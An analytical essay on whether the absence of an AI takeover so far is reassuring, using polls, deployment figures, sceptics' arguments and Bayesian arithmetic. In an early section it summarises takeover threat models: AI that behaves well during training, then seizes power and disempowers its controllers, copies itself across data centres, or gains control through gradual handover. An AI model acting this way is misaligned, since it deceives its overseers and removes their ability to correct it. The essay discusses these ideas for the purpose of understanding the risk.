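# Public fear of AI and the experience of using it: what "no takeover so far" shows

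## What counts as a takeover, and what has been deployed so far

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse. It may involve robots and violence, or neither. Writers have imagined such an event since at least Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Machines have since spread through factories, homes and offices, and no takeover has happened.

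Specialists disagree about how likely a takeover is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that expert opinion "varies greatly". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress would bring, goes further, saying that leading experts regard the risk as substantial. There are no past takeovers from which to estimate the likelihood, so a good deal depends on how one interprets the years without one.

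### Losing control for good

Researchers use the overlapping terms "takeover", "loss of control" and "disempowerment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It treats all such scenarios as hypothetical.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI systems could seize control. Future systems may outsmart humans, and many will probably pursue goals. If those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer to be fully in control, and may disempower the people who try to control them. A system clever enough to anticipate this conflict could behave well throughout training and gain power afterwards.

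Control could also pass to AI by handover, without a hostile act. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how this could happen through steps that each look sensible at the time. Companies and armies adopt AI to save time or money. The work then runs too fast for human staff to follow, so they need more AI to keep pace. Eventually, a government can't remove AI from its military without endangering the country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts both seizure and handover as loss of control, and the definition of takeover above also covers both.

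The philosopher Adam Bales sorts the possibilities by what happens to people. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises his work, AI systems might dominate humans by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they value, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised in this sense and still be rich and unharmed.

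The definitions differ on how permanent the loss must be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilisation, sets a strict standard, under which humans must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI and temporary delegation are not enough. A hospital that lets software assign its beds, for example, can take that decision back next week. The military in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a harder case, since the government could in principle remove the AI, but only with terrible consequences. That might already qualify as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording ("extremely costly or impossible"). It would not qualify under the strict standard as long as humans still had a realistic way to regain influence.

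The difference affects how confidently anyone can say that no takeover has occurred. A large-scale seizure would be hard to miss, but a gradual handover has no obvious date and would look much like ordinary automation in its early stages. No takeover has occurred by either standard, since companies can still switch off the systems they run and governments can still forbid them. For a gradual handover, though, that conclusion also depends on judging that the changes so far are reversible.

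### What a takeover is not

An AI takeover would not require robots with human motives to turn on their makers and fight a long war, as they do in films. Software can run a payment system or draft a ministry's orders without a body, and many researchers who worry about takeover expect AI to be indifferent to human beings rather than to hate them. The absence of hostile robots from the streets is therefore weak evidence about any scenario except the one in films.

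Job loss is a different harm from a takeover. A firm that replaces its clerks with software makes that decision itself and can hire clerks again. Mass unemployment could be a social disaster and still leave humans fully in charge of the response.

Accidents also differ from a takeover. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a lawyers' summary of the report, lists fabricated information, faulty code and misleading medical advice as typical reliability failures. Such failures can injure or kill people, but the operator can correct or withdraw the system, and nobody has lost the power to decide. In cases of misuse, such as a criminal using AI to plan a cyberattack, a human is in control and is the source of the harm.

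Experts' lists separate most of these harms, though not in exactly the same way. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions* describes an expert report that groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The expert report lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market. A gradual handover could fit under either malfunctions or systemic risks.

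A takeover can also begin as a different kind of problem. The routes to loss of control in *Superintelligence Strategy* include a person deliberately unleashing a powerful system, which begins as misuse, and growing dependence on automation, which begins as a change in who does the work. Whatever the cause, an event is a takeover if it ends with AI systems controlling the decisions and people unable to regain that control.

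### What people picture when a pollster says "AI"

These distinctions matter for reading opinion polls because most polls ask about "AI" without defining it. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) gives the best indication of what respondents take the term to mean. Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and for the first time asked them to name, in a few words, the type of AI that first came to mind. Staff then sorted the answers into categories.

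Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction followed at 8%, which Pew rounds to "about one-in-ten"; some of these people named films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned generative AI and large language models (the programs behind chatbots). A further 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology. The complete results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), also include work and employment at 1%, scams and fraud at 1%, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, at less than half of one percent. The margin of error for the whole sample is 1.6 percentage points.

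If a pollster asked these same people whether AI worries them, a "yes" could refer to a chatbot that invents facts, a faked video, losing a job or the machine in *The Terminator*. Some of the specific fears recorded in the survey have nothing to do with takeover. For example, 71% of respondents expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure. General worry could rise because of data leaks, or fall because chatbots had become more accurate, without any change in opinion about takeover.

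Pew asked what came to mind first, though, so the 8% does not measure how many Americans fear a robot uprising. Someone who says "ChatGPT" may still think of a takeover when asked about the worst that AI could do, and someone who says "Terminator" may find the idea silly. Pew also asked for a "type" of AI, which probably steered people towards products they knew. The result is most safely used as a warning about vague questions, because a pollster who wants to learn what people think about takeover has to describe it.

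Hardly anyone who answered thought of agents first, although agents are the products most similar to the systems in takeover scenarios.

### Robots, chatbots and agents

Industrial robots have been in use since the early 1960s, when General Motors installed a mechanical arm called Unimate. By 2025 about 5 million were operating in the world's factories, up 9% from a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics.

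Few of these machines resemble the robots of film. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian report on the federation's figures, puts worldwide sales of humanoid robots for industrial and professional use at about 7,000 in 2025, when factories installed 603,000 industrial robots. Buyers wanted many of the humanoids to produce training data for AI models, not to do ordinary work. The usual household robot is a vacuum cleaner. *Americans and AI 2026*, the main report on Pew's February survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 13% of US adults had a robot vacuum with AI features.

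Consumer chatbots in their present form date from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported in December, from a press briefing, that OpenAI claims more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Independent surveys also find wide use. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. In 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question, 33% said they had ever used one.

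Most of this experience is recent. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report, collects the weekly user figures that OpenAI has published: 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Assuming straight-line growth between these figures and adding up the weekly users, roughly half of all ChatGPT use in the four years since its launch falls within the past twelve months.

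Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, are even newer than chatbots. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) explains that users delegate multi-step tasks to agents, which can inspect files, run commands, operate other software and create or change documents without further instruction. The paper studies Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at first for programmers. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same months, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI and two others were its paid contractors, so the paper is a company's account of its own product, but it draws on usage data that outsiders lack.

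At the end of September 2026, OpenAI said Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users, about 3% as many as ChatGPT, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Other agents have since reached ordinary subscribers. Mediasat describes OpenAI's "dots", which run continuously, act without a prompt, watch a user's email and calendar, and browse the web on their own remote computer. They can also make purchases, but the user has to confirm every payment and so can see that this small decision is still theirs.

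The best-known robots and the machines used longest thus have narrow jobs, while the systems with the most freedom to act have been used for the shortest time and by the fewest people.

### A society's experience and a person's

Deployment experience is what people learn from AI systems and robots in real use. The phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A society gains deployment experience through its whole history with the machines, including years of service, accidents, investigations, and events that most users never witness, such as the security incidents that AI agents caused in 2026. A person gains it by using a product. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes and help with letters every day for two years has learned how often it makes mistakes at such tasks and how it responds to correction, but almost nothing about what would happen if thousands of agents ran a supply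 chain.

According to Pew, about half of American adults use chatbots and about half do not, but no AI takeover has happened in the society both groups share. If users are less afraid of AI than non-users, the lack of a takeover cannot by itself explain the gap. The gap must come from using chatbots, from what people have heard about AI, or from ways the two groups already differed before anyone started using chatbots.

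How much the society's decades without a takeover should lower anyone's estimate of the danger ahead depends partly on whether the hazard rate changes over time. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. For example, if a shop sells 1,000 washing machines of the same model and 20 break down in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 2%. If 600 have never broken down by the start of the tenth year, and 90 of those fail during that year, the hazard rate has risen to 15%. The owners of those 600 machines had gone nine years without a fault, but their risk was much greater in the tenth year than in the first.

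Hazard rates can also fall. Some products fail mostly in their first weeks because of factory faults, so a machine that survives that period is less likely to fail than a new one. A clean record can therefore precede either a low or a high hazard rate, and telling which requires some knowledge of how failures arise. Repairers have that knowledge for washing machines because they have seen thousands wear out. For AI takeover, there is only one history to learn from, and the AI systems in it keep changing.

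Only observation can tell us whether people who live with robots and AI become less afraid of them. How afraid people feel may not match what their experience shows about the risk. After nine years without a breakdown, the owner of the washing machine has probably stopped thinking about breakdowns, but the hazard rate in the tenth year is still 15%.

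## The argument that the record so far is reassuring

A common reply to warnings about AI takeover is that people have lived with computers and robots for decades and nothing of the kind has happened. Written out in full, the reply has four premises:

1. AI systems and robots are in wide use, and no takeover has occurred.
2. If a takeover were likely, people would by now have seen one, or at least its early signs.
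3. Later systems will resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter.
4. The record is not owed to safeguards that may fail, or to a bias in what people are able to observe.

So a future takeover is unlikely.

In conversation, people tend to state only premise 1, although the argument depends mostly on the others. Premise 2 is needed for the record to count as evidence, because if only machines far more capable than today's could take over, there would have been no takeover so far whether the danger ahead was large or small. Premise 3 extends the conclusion to systems that nobody has built yet. Premise 4 rules out other explanations for the record. A factory may have no injuries because its machines are harmless or because its dangerous machines have good guards.

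### Pinker's case

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker made this case in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He reviewed the AI programs of the 2010s, which could caption photographs and win at Go, and called each one an "idiot savant" that failed outside its speciality. He saw no sign of the runaway self-improvement that some writers expected, and wrote that none of the programs had "made a move toward taking over the lab."

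That sentence is all he says about the record. He spends most of the article on reasons to expect such a record, reasons that would apply even if AI were brand new.

His main reason is that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. Humans combine cleverness with a drive to beat rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both, but he argues that engineers who design a mind can leave the drive out.

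This argument works well against the robots in films but less well against the seizure described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which requires a conflict of goals but no desire for power for its own sake. Pinker does discuss a related worry, that a machine might follow an instruction too literally, as when an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He considers these scenarios self-refuting because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire human brains but can't work out what its instructions meant. Today's chatbots are evidence for the last point, since they usually understand what a request means. But a machine could understand its makers perfectly and still pursue something else, as Pinker's own distinction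 between intelligence and goals allows.

He also trusts engineers to build in safety. AI, he writes, is "developed incrementally, designed to satisfy multiple conditions, tested before it is implemented". He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Russell warns about advanced AI, so his remark may describe a standard that AI developers have yet to meet. Pinker's trust in testing also fits poorly with premise 4, because if testing and correction explain the record, it will last only as long as they keep up with the systems.

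Finally, Pinker argues that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". A machine that designs a faster chip still needs a factory, energy and materials to make it. Milton Mueller, of Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project, later made a similar argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied to Mueller in *Import AI 375* (2024). Clark agreed that a dangerous system would need physical reach, and said people worry about a system that copies itself across data centres and other infrastructure and coordinates the copies. The argument about cooperation does not apply to a gradual handover, in which people cooperate willingly.

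Parts of the article are now out of date. In 2018 Pinker knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning a single system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. In 2024 Clark answered Mueller that companies backed by tens of billions of dollars were trying to build one. Pinker also reported that most AI experts were not seriously worried. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) supports this, quoting Yoshua Bengio as saying that what worried people in his field was "fear-mongering". Bengio now leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control. These changes weaken the parts of Pinker's case that rely on the narrow programs and calm experts of the 2010s, though they don't show that a takeover is coming. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since defended premise 3 on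 other grounds.

Pinker anticipates the objection that a clean record doesn't rule out a later disaster. He attributes it to pessimists who have had to concede that life is getting better, and who tell the joke about a man who falls off a roof and says "So far so good" as he passes each floor. Pinker responds by going through the threats one at a time, and judges nuclear war and climate change to be serious but solvable and AI takeover to be "more dubious". He grants that nobody can promise a catastrophe will never happen, and he does not show that the pessimists' reasoning is bad.

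This is a sensible way to answer the retort. The falling man's record is worthless because everyone knows he will hit the pavement, so the dispute should be about whether there is reason to expect a similar disaster from AI. But the record then adds little to the argument, since readers who accept Pinker's account of intelligence hardly need it. Those who reject his account get only his one sentence about programs and labs.

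Other sceptics also rely mainly on claims about how AI works. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts about three dozen objections to AI risk into six groups. They include several of Pinker's reasons, such as that drives for control don't appear unless someone programs them in, and that a very capable AI would not make stupid mistakes. None of the headings mentions that a takeover hasn't happened yet. Yampolskiy opposes the sceptics and compares them to people who deny climate change, but he had no obvious motive to leave out an objection he could have attacked.

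### The argument from past false alarms

A related argument is about the people who give warnings rather than the machines: earlier alarms about technology were false, so this one is too. Popular versions often use a single example, such as coffee, which rulers once feared and people now drink every morning.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, makes a much fuller case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years just after the First World War, and says trains and electric light had caused no such fear. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through air attack. Civilisation survived the bombing that followed. Landau-Taylor finds the same pattern in later fears of nuclear fallout and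 nuclear winter, in Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass starvation in the 1970s, and in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that industry would run out of raw materials. In his account, intellectuals first show that a catastrophe is possible in principle. Some of them and their popularisers then treat it as imminent, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He concludes that such stories attract a large audience even when the arguments behind them are flawed.

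If Landau-Taylor is right, the spread of fear about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. This doesn't mean that AI is safe, and he doesn't claim that it does. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. Some of his cases are poor examples of false alarms, because people acted on the warnings. He explains that rivers and city air recovered because industry developed filters and waste treatment, and most wealthy countries made them compulsory in the 1970s. People later acted on warnings about the Y2K computer bug too.

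The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered the popular version of the argument in "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument" (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a list of false alarms proves little without a list of true ones. Some prophecies of mass death came true, he writes, such as those about the Second World War and AIDS. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done great harm. To infer that the warning about AI is probably another needless panic, someone would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

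How far to trust an alarm depends on the share of past alarms that came true. His tobacco example doesn't belong in that count, because he describes a danger that raised too little alarm. It is evidence against the broader claim that people always worry too much.

Even a good count of past false warnings might not reassure anyone. Suppose a historian collected 100 informed warnings about comparable dangers and found that 90 were false. Going by that record alone, a new warning that people could permanently lose control of AI would have a 10% chance of being right, which is high for an outcome that can't be reversed. The result would also depend heavily on which warnings the historian considered comparable.

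Alexander also argues that someone who goes looking for a false alarm and finds one has shown only that false alarms exist, which everybody knew. A false alarm picked at random from all past alarms would be slightly stronger evidence. He applies the same test to his own side. Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed that story, but he concedes that one mistaken denial proves as little as one mistaken alarm.

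A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten offered what may be the best defence of the false-alarm argument, that most threats don't materialise when the people announcing them gain from being believed. This is a useful rule for dealing with salesmen, and it may be fair to apply it to some AI companies. Another reader observed that moral panics commonly come from prominent people who barely understand the subject, but Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are leading AI researchers.

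### GPT-2 as a false alarm

AI has its own much-cited false alarm. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version because it was concerned about malicious use. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing.

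In all four, a person uses the program to do harm. OpenAI did not warn that GPT-2 might escape human control. The announcement also did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) and many others attribute to the company. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Some researchers approved of the precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The takeover theme came from *The Guardian*, not from OpenAI's list. The newspaper told its readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse" in a headline that RubicOnline (2026) recalls.

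OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. By then OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

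Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, reviewed it five years later. He found that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released long afterwards, and that the effects up to 2024 were less serious than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use was one that OpenAI had left out, the mass production of low-grade text to make money online. He concluded that people in his position are poor at judging when a foreseen harm will arrive and how large and severe it will be. Clark was assessing his own work, which is a reason for some caution about his claim that everything happened, although his conclusion reflects poorly on him.

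OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was therefore wrong about that model, though its concerns did apply to later ones. The episode is good evidence that AI developers misjudge the timing and severity of risks, but it isn't a failed prediction of takeover, because OpenAI didn't predict one.

The same dispute returned in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview. This time the company published findings. The Decoder reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser in a test where its predecessor had managed two. About two months later, Anthropic put Mythos on sale with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, saw a repeat of the 2019 routine: "Scare, hype, release." He is right that Anthropic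 stood to gain from the publicity. But Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models once it had safeguards ready, so the later release doesn't show that the alarm was false. The feared harm was again misuse, in this case people using the model to break into computers.

### What the worried authors predicted

The best-known early warnings about machines taking control depend on a condition that nobody has yet met. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) asked what would follow if people could build thinking machines. He thought that such machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control "at some stage", though he did not say when.

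The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, set out the mechanism in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

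Decades of experience with factory arms, chess programs and chatbots don't prove either man wrong. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst when the water reaches ten metres, years at six metres don't prove her wrong. Today's systems beat people at many tasks, but none yet meets Good's definition.

Good did make one prediction that time could test. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. He underestimated how hard the machine would be to build. That is only indirect evidence against his view of what would happen afterwards, since he may have misjudged that too.

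Landau-Taylor complains that careful authors avoid saying their worst fears will come true, and so never have to admit a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings inspired much of the organised campaign against AI takeover, makes a point of giving no dates. The complaint is partly fair. If no past event could have refuted a warning, the fact that it hasn't been refuted doesn't support it, and it has to rely on the reasons its author gives. Other authors have risked being wrong by giving dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, named 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and the team's median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. If those years pass without it, the team will have been wrong about the pace of progress, but that won't settle whether people could control such a machine.

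## How much a record without disaster can prove

The reassuring argument rests on its second premise, that if a takeover were likely, people would by now have seen one or at least its early signs. Whether it is true depends on what "likely" means and how many years have passed. With a figure for each, a reader can use simple arithmetic to work out how much the absence of a takeover should change anyone's mind.

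### When absence of evidence counts

Failing to find evidence of something can be evidence against it, so the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. Suppose a householder wonders whether she has a mouse. Before she looks at the kitchen floor, her estimate is an average of the estimates she would hold after finding droppings and after finding a clean floor, weighted by how likely each finding is. If droppings would raise her estimate, a clean floor has to lower it.

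A record without disaster may lower the probability of one by very little, though. In a passage quoted on Econlib, an economics site, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the same proof and adds that a missing observation can be strong or very weak evidence against a cause, depending on how likely the cause was to produce it. For example, fossils form so rarely that gaps in the fossil record prove little.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. In its odds form it reads:

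posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against its rival before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose the householder starts at even odds, 1 to 1. A mouse living in the kitchen would leave droppings nine nights out of ten, so a clean floor has a probability of 0.1 if there is a mouse and 1 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, the odds fall to 1 to 10, and the probability of a mouse falls from 50% to 9%. If the mouse would instead live in the attic and visit the kitchen one night in a hundred, the same clean floor gives a ratio of 0.99, and she should still put the probability just below 50%.

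### A high hazard against a low one

For AI takeover, the evidence is the number of years that have passed without one, and the competing hypotheses are different yearly probabilities of takeover. Suppose the probability is 10% under one hypothesis and 0.1% under the other, and an undecided person gives each hypothesis a 50% chance of being right.

Consumer chatbots have been around for about four years. If the risk of an AI takeover is 10% a year, the probability of four years without one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.656. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the probability is 0.996. The likelihood ratio is 0.656 divided by 0.996, or 0.66, so someone who started by giving each estimate a 50% chance of being right would now give the 10% estimate about a 40% chance. After ten years without a takeover, the probabilities would be 0.349 and 0.990, the ratio would be 0.35, and the chance that the 10%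 estimate is right would fall to about 26%.

The undecided person has good reason to worry less after ten years without a takeover. Her estimate of the chance of a takeover in the next year falls from about 5% to 2.7%. The estimate falls slowly because most years would probably be quiet even if the hazard were 10% a year. The probability she gives the high-hazard view would drop below 5% only after 29 quiet years.

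The evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Someone who began 95% sure of the high hazard should still be 87% sure after ten years without a takeover, while someone who began at 5% should be at about 2%. That record therefore can't settle their disagreement, and they would have to discuss why their starting estimates were so far apart.

### A danger that has not started yet

Both of those views assume that the hazard is the same every year. Many people who worry about takeover instead believe the threshold hypothesis, which says that the risk stays near zero until AI systems pass some level of ability and is high afterwards. Their reasons concern what more capable systems could do, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on those reasons.

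Suppose three views each have a probability of one third: disaster is impossible, disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, or disaster is possible only past a threshold that no system has reached yet. Ten years without disaster would be certain on the first and third views, and would have a probability of 0.349 on the second.

| View | Before | Probability of ten quiet years | After |
|---|---|---|---|
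| No hazard | 33% | 1 | 43% |
| 10% a year | 33% | 0.349 | 15% |
| Threshold not yet reached | 33% | 1 | 43% |

The threshold view has become more probable, although nothing has happened. Under Bayes' rule, the 10% view loses probability, and the two views that predicted a quiet decade gain it in equal shares. The combined probability of the two worrying views still falls from 67% to 57%, which is some reassurance. But it can't fall below 50%, however many more quiet years pass before the threshold, because those years are equally likely whether the danger doesn't exist or hasn't begun.

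This can be used to protect a theory from evidence, so a person who believes in a threshold should be willing to say roughly when systems might cross it. Suppose she had given a 30% chance that they would cross it during those ten years and that a takeover would follow at once. If her view is right, a decade without a takeover then had a probability of 0.7 instead of 1, and the probability of her view ends at 34%, almost where it began. I. J. Good took the same kind of risk when he gave a date for his ultraintelligent machine.

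### The largest hazard that a clean record allows

Statisticians have another way to use a record with no events in it, which doesn't require anyone to choose rival views in advance. They look for the largest hazard that is still reasonably compatible with the record. By convention, this is the hazard at which a record that clean would have had only a 5% chance. If p is the yearly hazard and n the number of clean years, then

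(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Four years without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of about 53% on the yearly hazard, and ten years give a bound of about 26%. The ten-year bound means that if the hazard were any higher than 26% a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be less than one in twenty. It doesn't mean that the hazard is probably close to 26%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower. The true hazard could be zero, but ten years are too few to exclude a hazard of, say, 20% a year by this standard.

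Doctors use the rule of three as a shortcut for the same calculation. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the shortcut works because the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in 1983 with "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about an operation with no complications, or when they had not yet had a disaster of their own.

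The shortcut matches the exact bound to the nearest percentage point when there are more than about 30 trials, according to *The First Positive*, a paper on interpreting medical tests. For ten years it gives 30% when the exact answer is 26%, and for four years it gives 75% instead of 53%, so it shouldn't be used for the chatbot era.

Counting from the first industrial robot extends the record past 30 years, to about 65 years without a takeover, and gives an upper bound of 4.5% a year. This calculation treats every year as an equally good test of the same hazard, including the years when the most advanced robot in service was a mechanical arm in a car factory. Even if that were acceptable, a hazard of 4.5% a year would mean a 60% chance of at least one takeover over the following twenty years.

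An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The First Positive* considers a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 trials. A person who tests positive has a 1.7% chance of having the condition if the false positive rate is at its upper bound of 3 in 13,000, and a 100% chance if it is at its lower bound of zero. A doctor can't advise a patient from a range that wide, so she has to use what else she knows about how the test works. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such knowledge openly, and warns that putting cautious upper bounds into further calculations may produce results that are the opposite of cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that the pessimism in each upper bound compounds when someone combines several of them.

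The warning applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A pessimist who quotes 26% a year as the risk of takeover is treating an upper limit as an estimate, and an optimist who says the record proves the risk is tiny is making the same mistake with the lower end of the range.

### Counting conversations instead of years

Ten years may seem an unfairly small sample. People have held an enormous number of conversations with chatbots, and none has ended in a takeover. If each conversation counts as a trial, n may be a trillion instead of ten, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of three in a trillion on the chance of a takeover per conversation.

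That bound is for a single conversation, though, and people will go on to hold a great many more. To see what follows, it helps to use a formula that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose nobody knows anything about p, now the chance that a trial passes cleanly, and so treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. For a given p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is p^n, and the average of p^n over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean trials in a row is, in the same way, 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more trials will be clean, given that n already have been:

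(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1 this becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After ten clean years, the chance that the next year will also be clean is 11/12, or 92%, and the chance that the next ten will all be clean is 11/21, or 52%.

If the record is counted in conversations, then after a trillion clean ones, the chance that the next one goes wrong is about one in a trillion. But the chance that the next trillion are all clean is almost exactly one half. Whatever the unit, a record has about an even chance of lasting as long again. A smaller unit lowers the risk per trial but raises the number of future trials, and the two effects cancel out.

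Counting conversations instead of years makes the forecast worse, because use is growing. About half of all ChatGPT use has taken place in the past twelve months, so at the past year's pace, people would match all use so far in two more years. The forecast then gives an even chance of a takeover within about two years, compared with five when counting years since ChatGPT's launch.

Neither forecast is credible, because both assume a uniform prior on the chance of takeover. Before any evidence comes in, that prior implies a one in two chance of disaster in the next trial, whether a trial is a year or a single request for a recipe.

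A more reasonable prior would give some weight to the possibility that the risk is exactly zero. Suppose someone puts 50% on zero risk and spreads the other 50% evenly over all other values. After ten years without a disaster, her probability of zero risk rises to 92%, and her probability that the next ten years will also pass without one is 96%, compared with 52% if she had spread all her probability evenly. If she had started with only 10% on zero risk, those figures would be 55% and 79%. A long record without disaster can therefore justify high confidence for someone who already thought the danger might not exist.

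With this prior, the result depends heavily on the unit. After a trillion conversations without a takeover, the same person would be all but certain that the risk is zero, but counting differently can't justify moving from 92% to near certainty. When she spread half of her belief evenly over the possible risks per conversation, she put nearly all of it on absurdly high risks, which would have led to a takeover on the first day. Zero risk came to look almost certain because the record ruled out those implausible alternatives.

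A serious rival hypothesis is that the risk of takeover is 10% a year. If people hold a trillion conversations a year, that is roughly one in ten trillion per conversation, but a year without a takeover still has a probability of 90%. The likelihood ratio is the same as before, so counting conversations adds no evidence when the hypotheses are about the same hazard.

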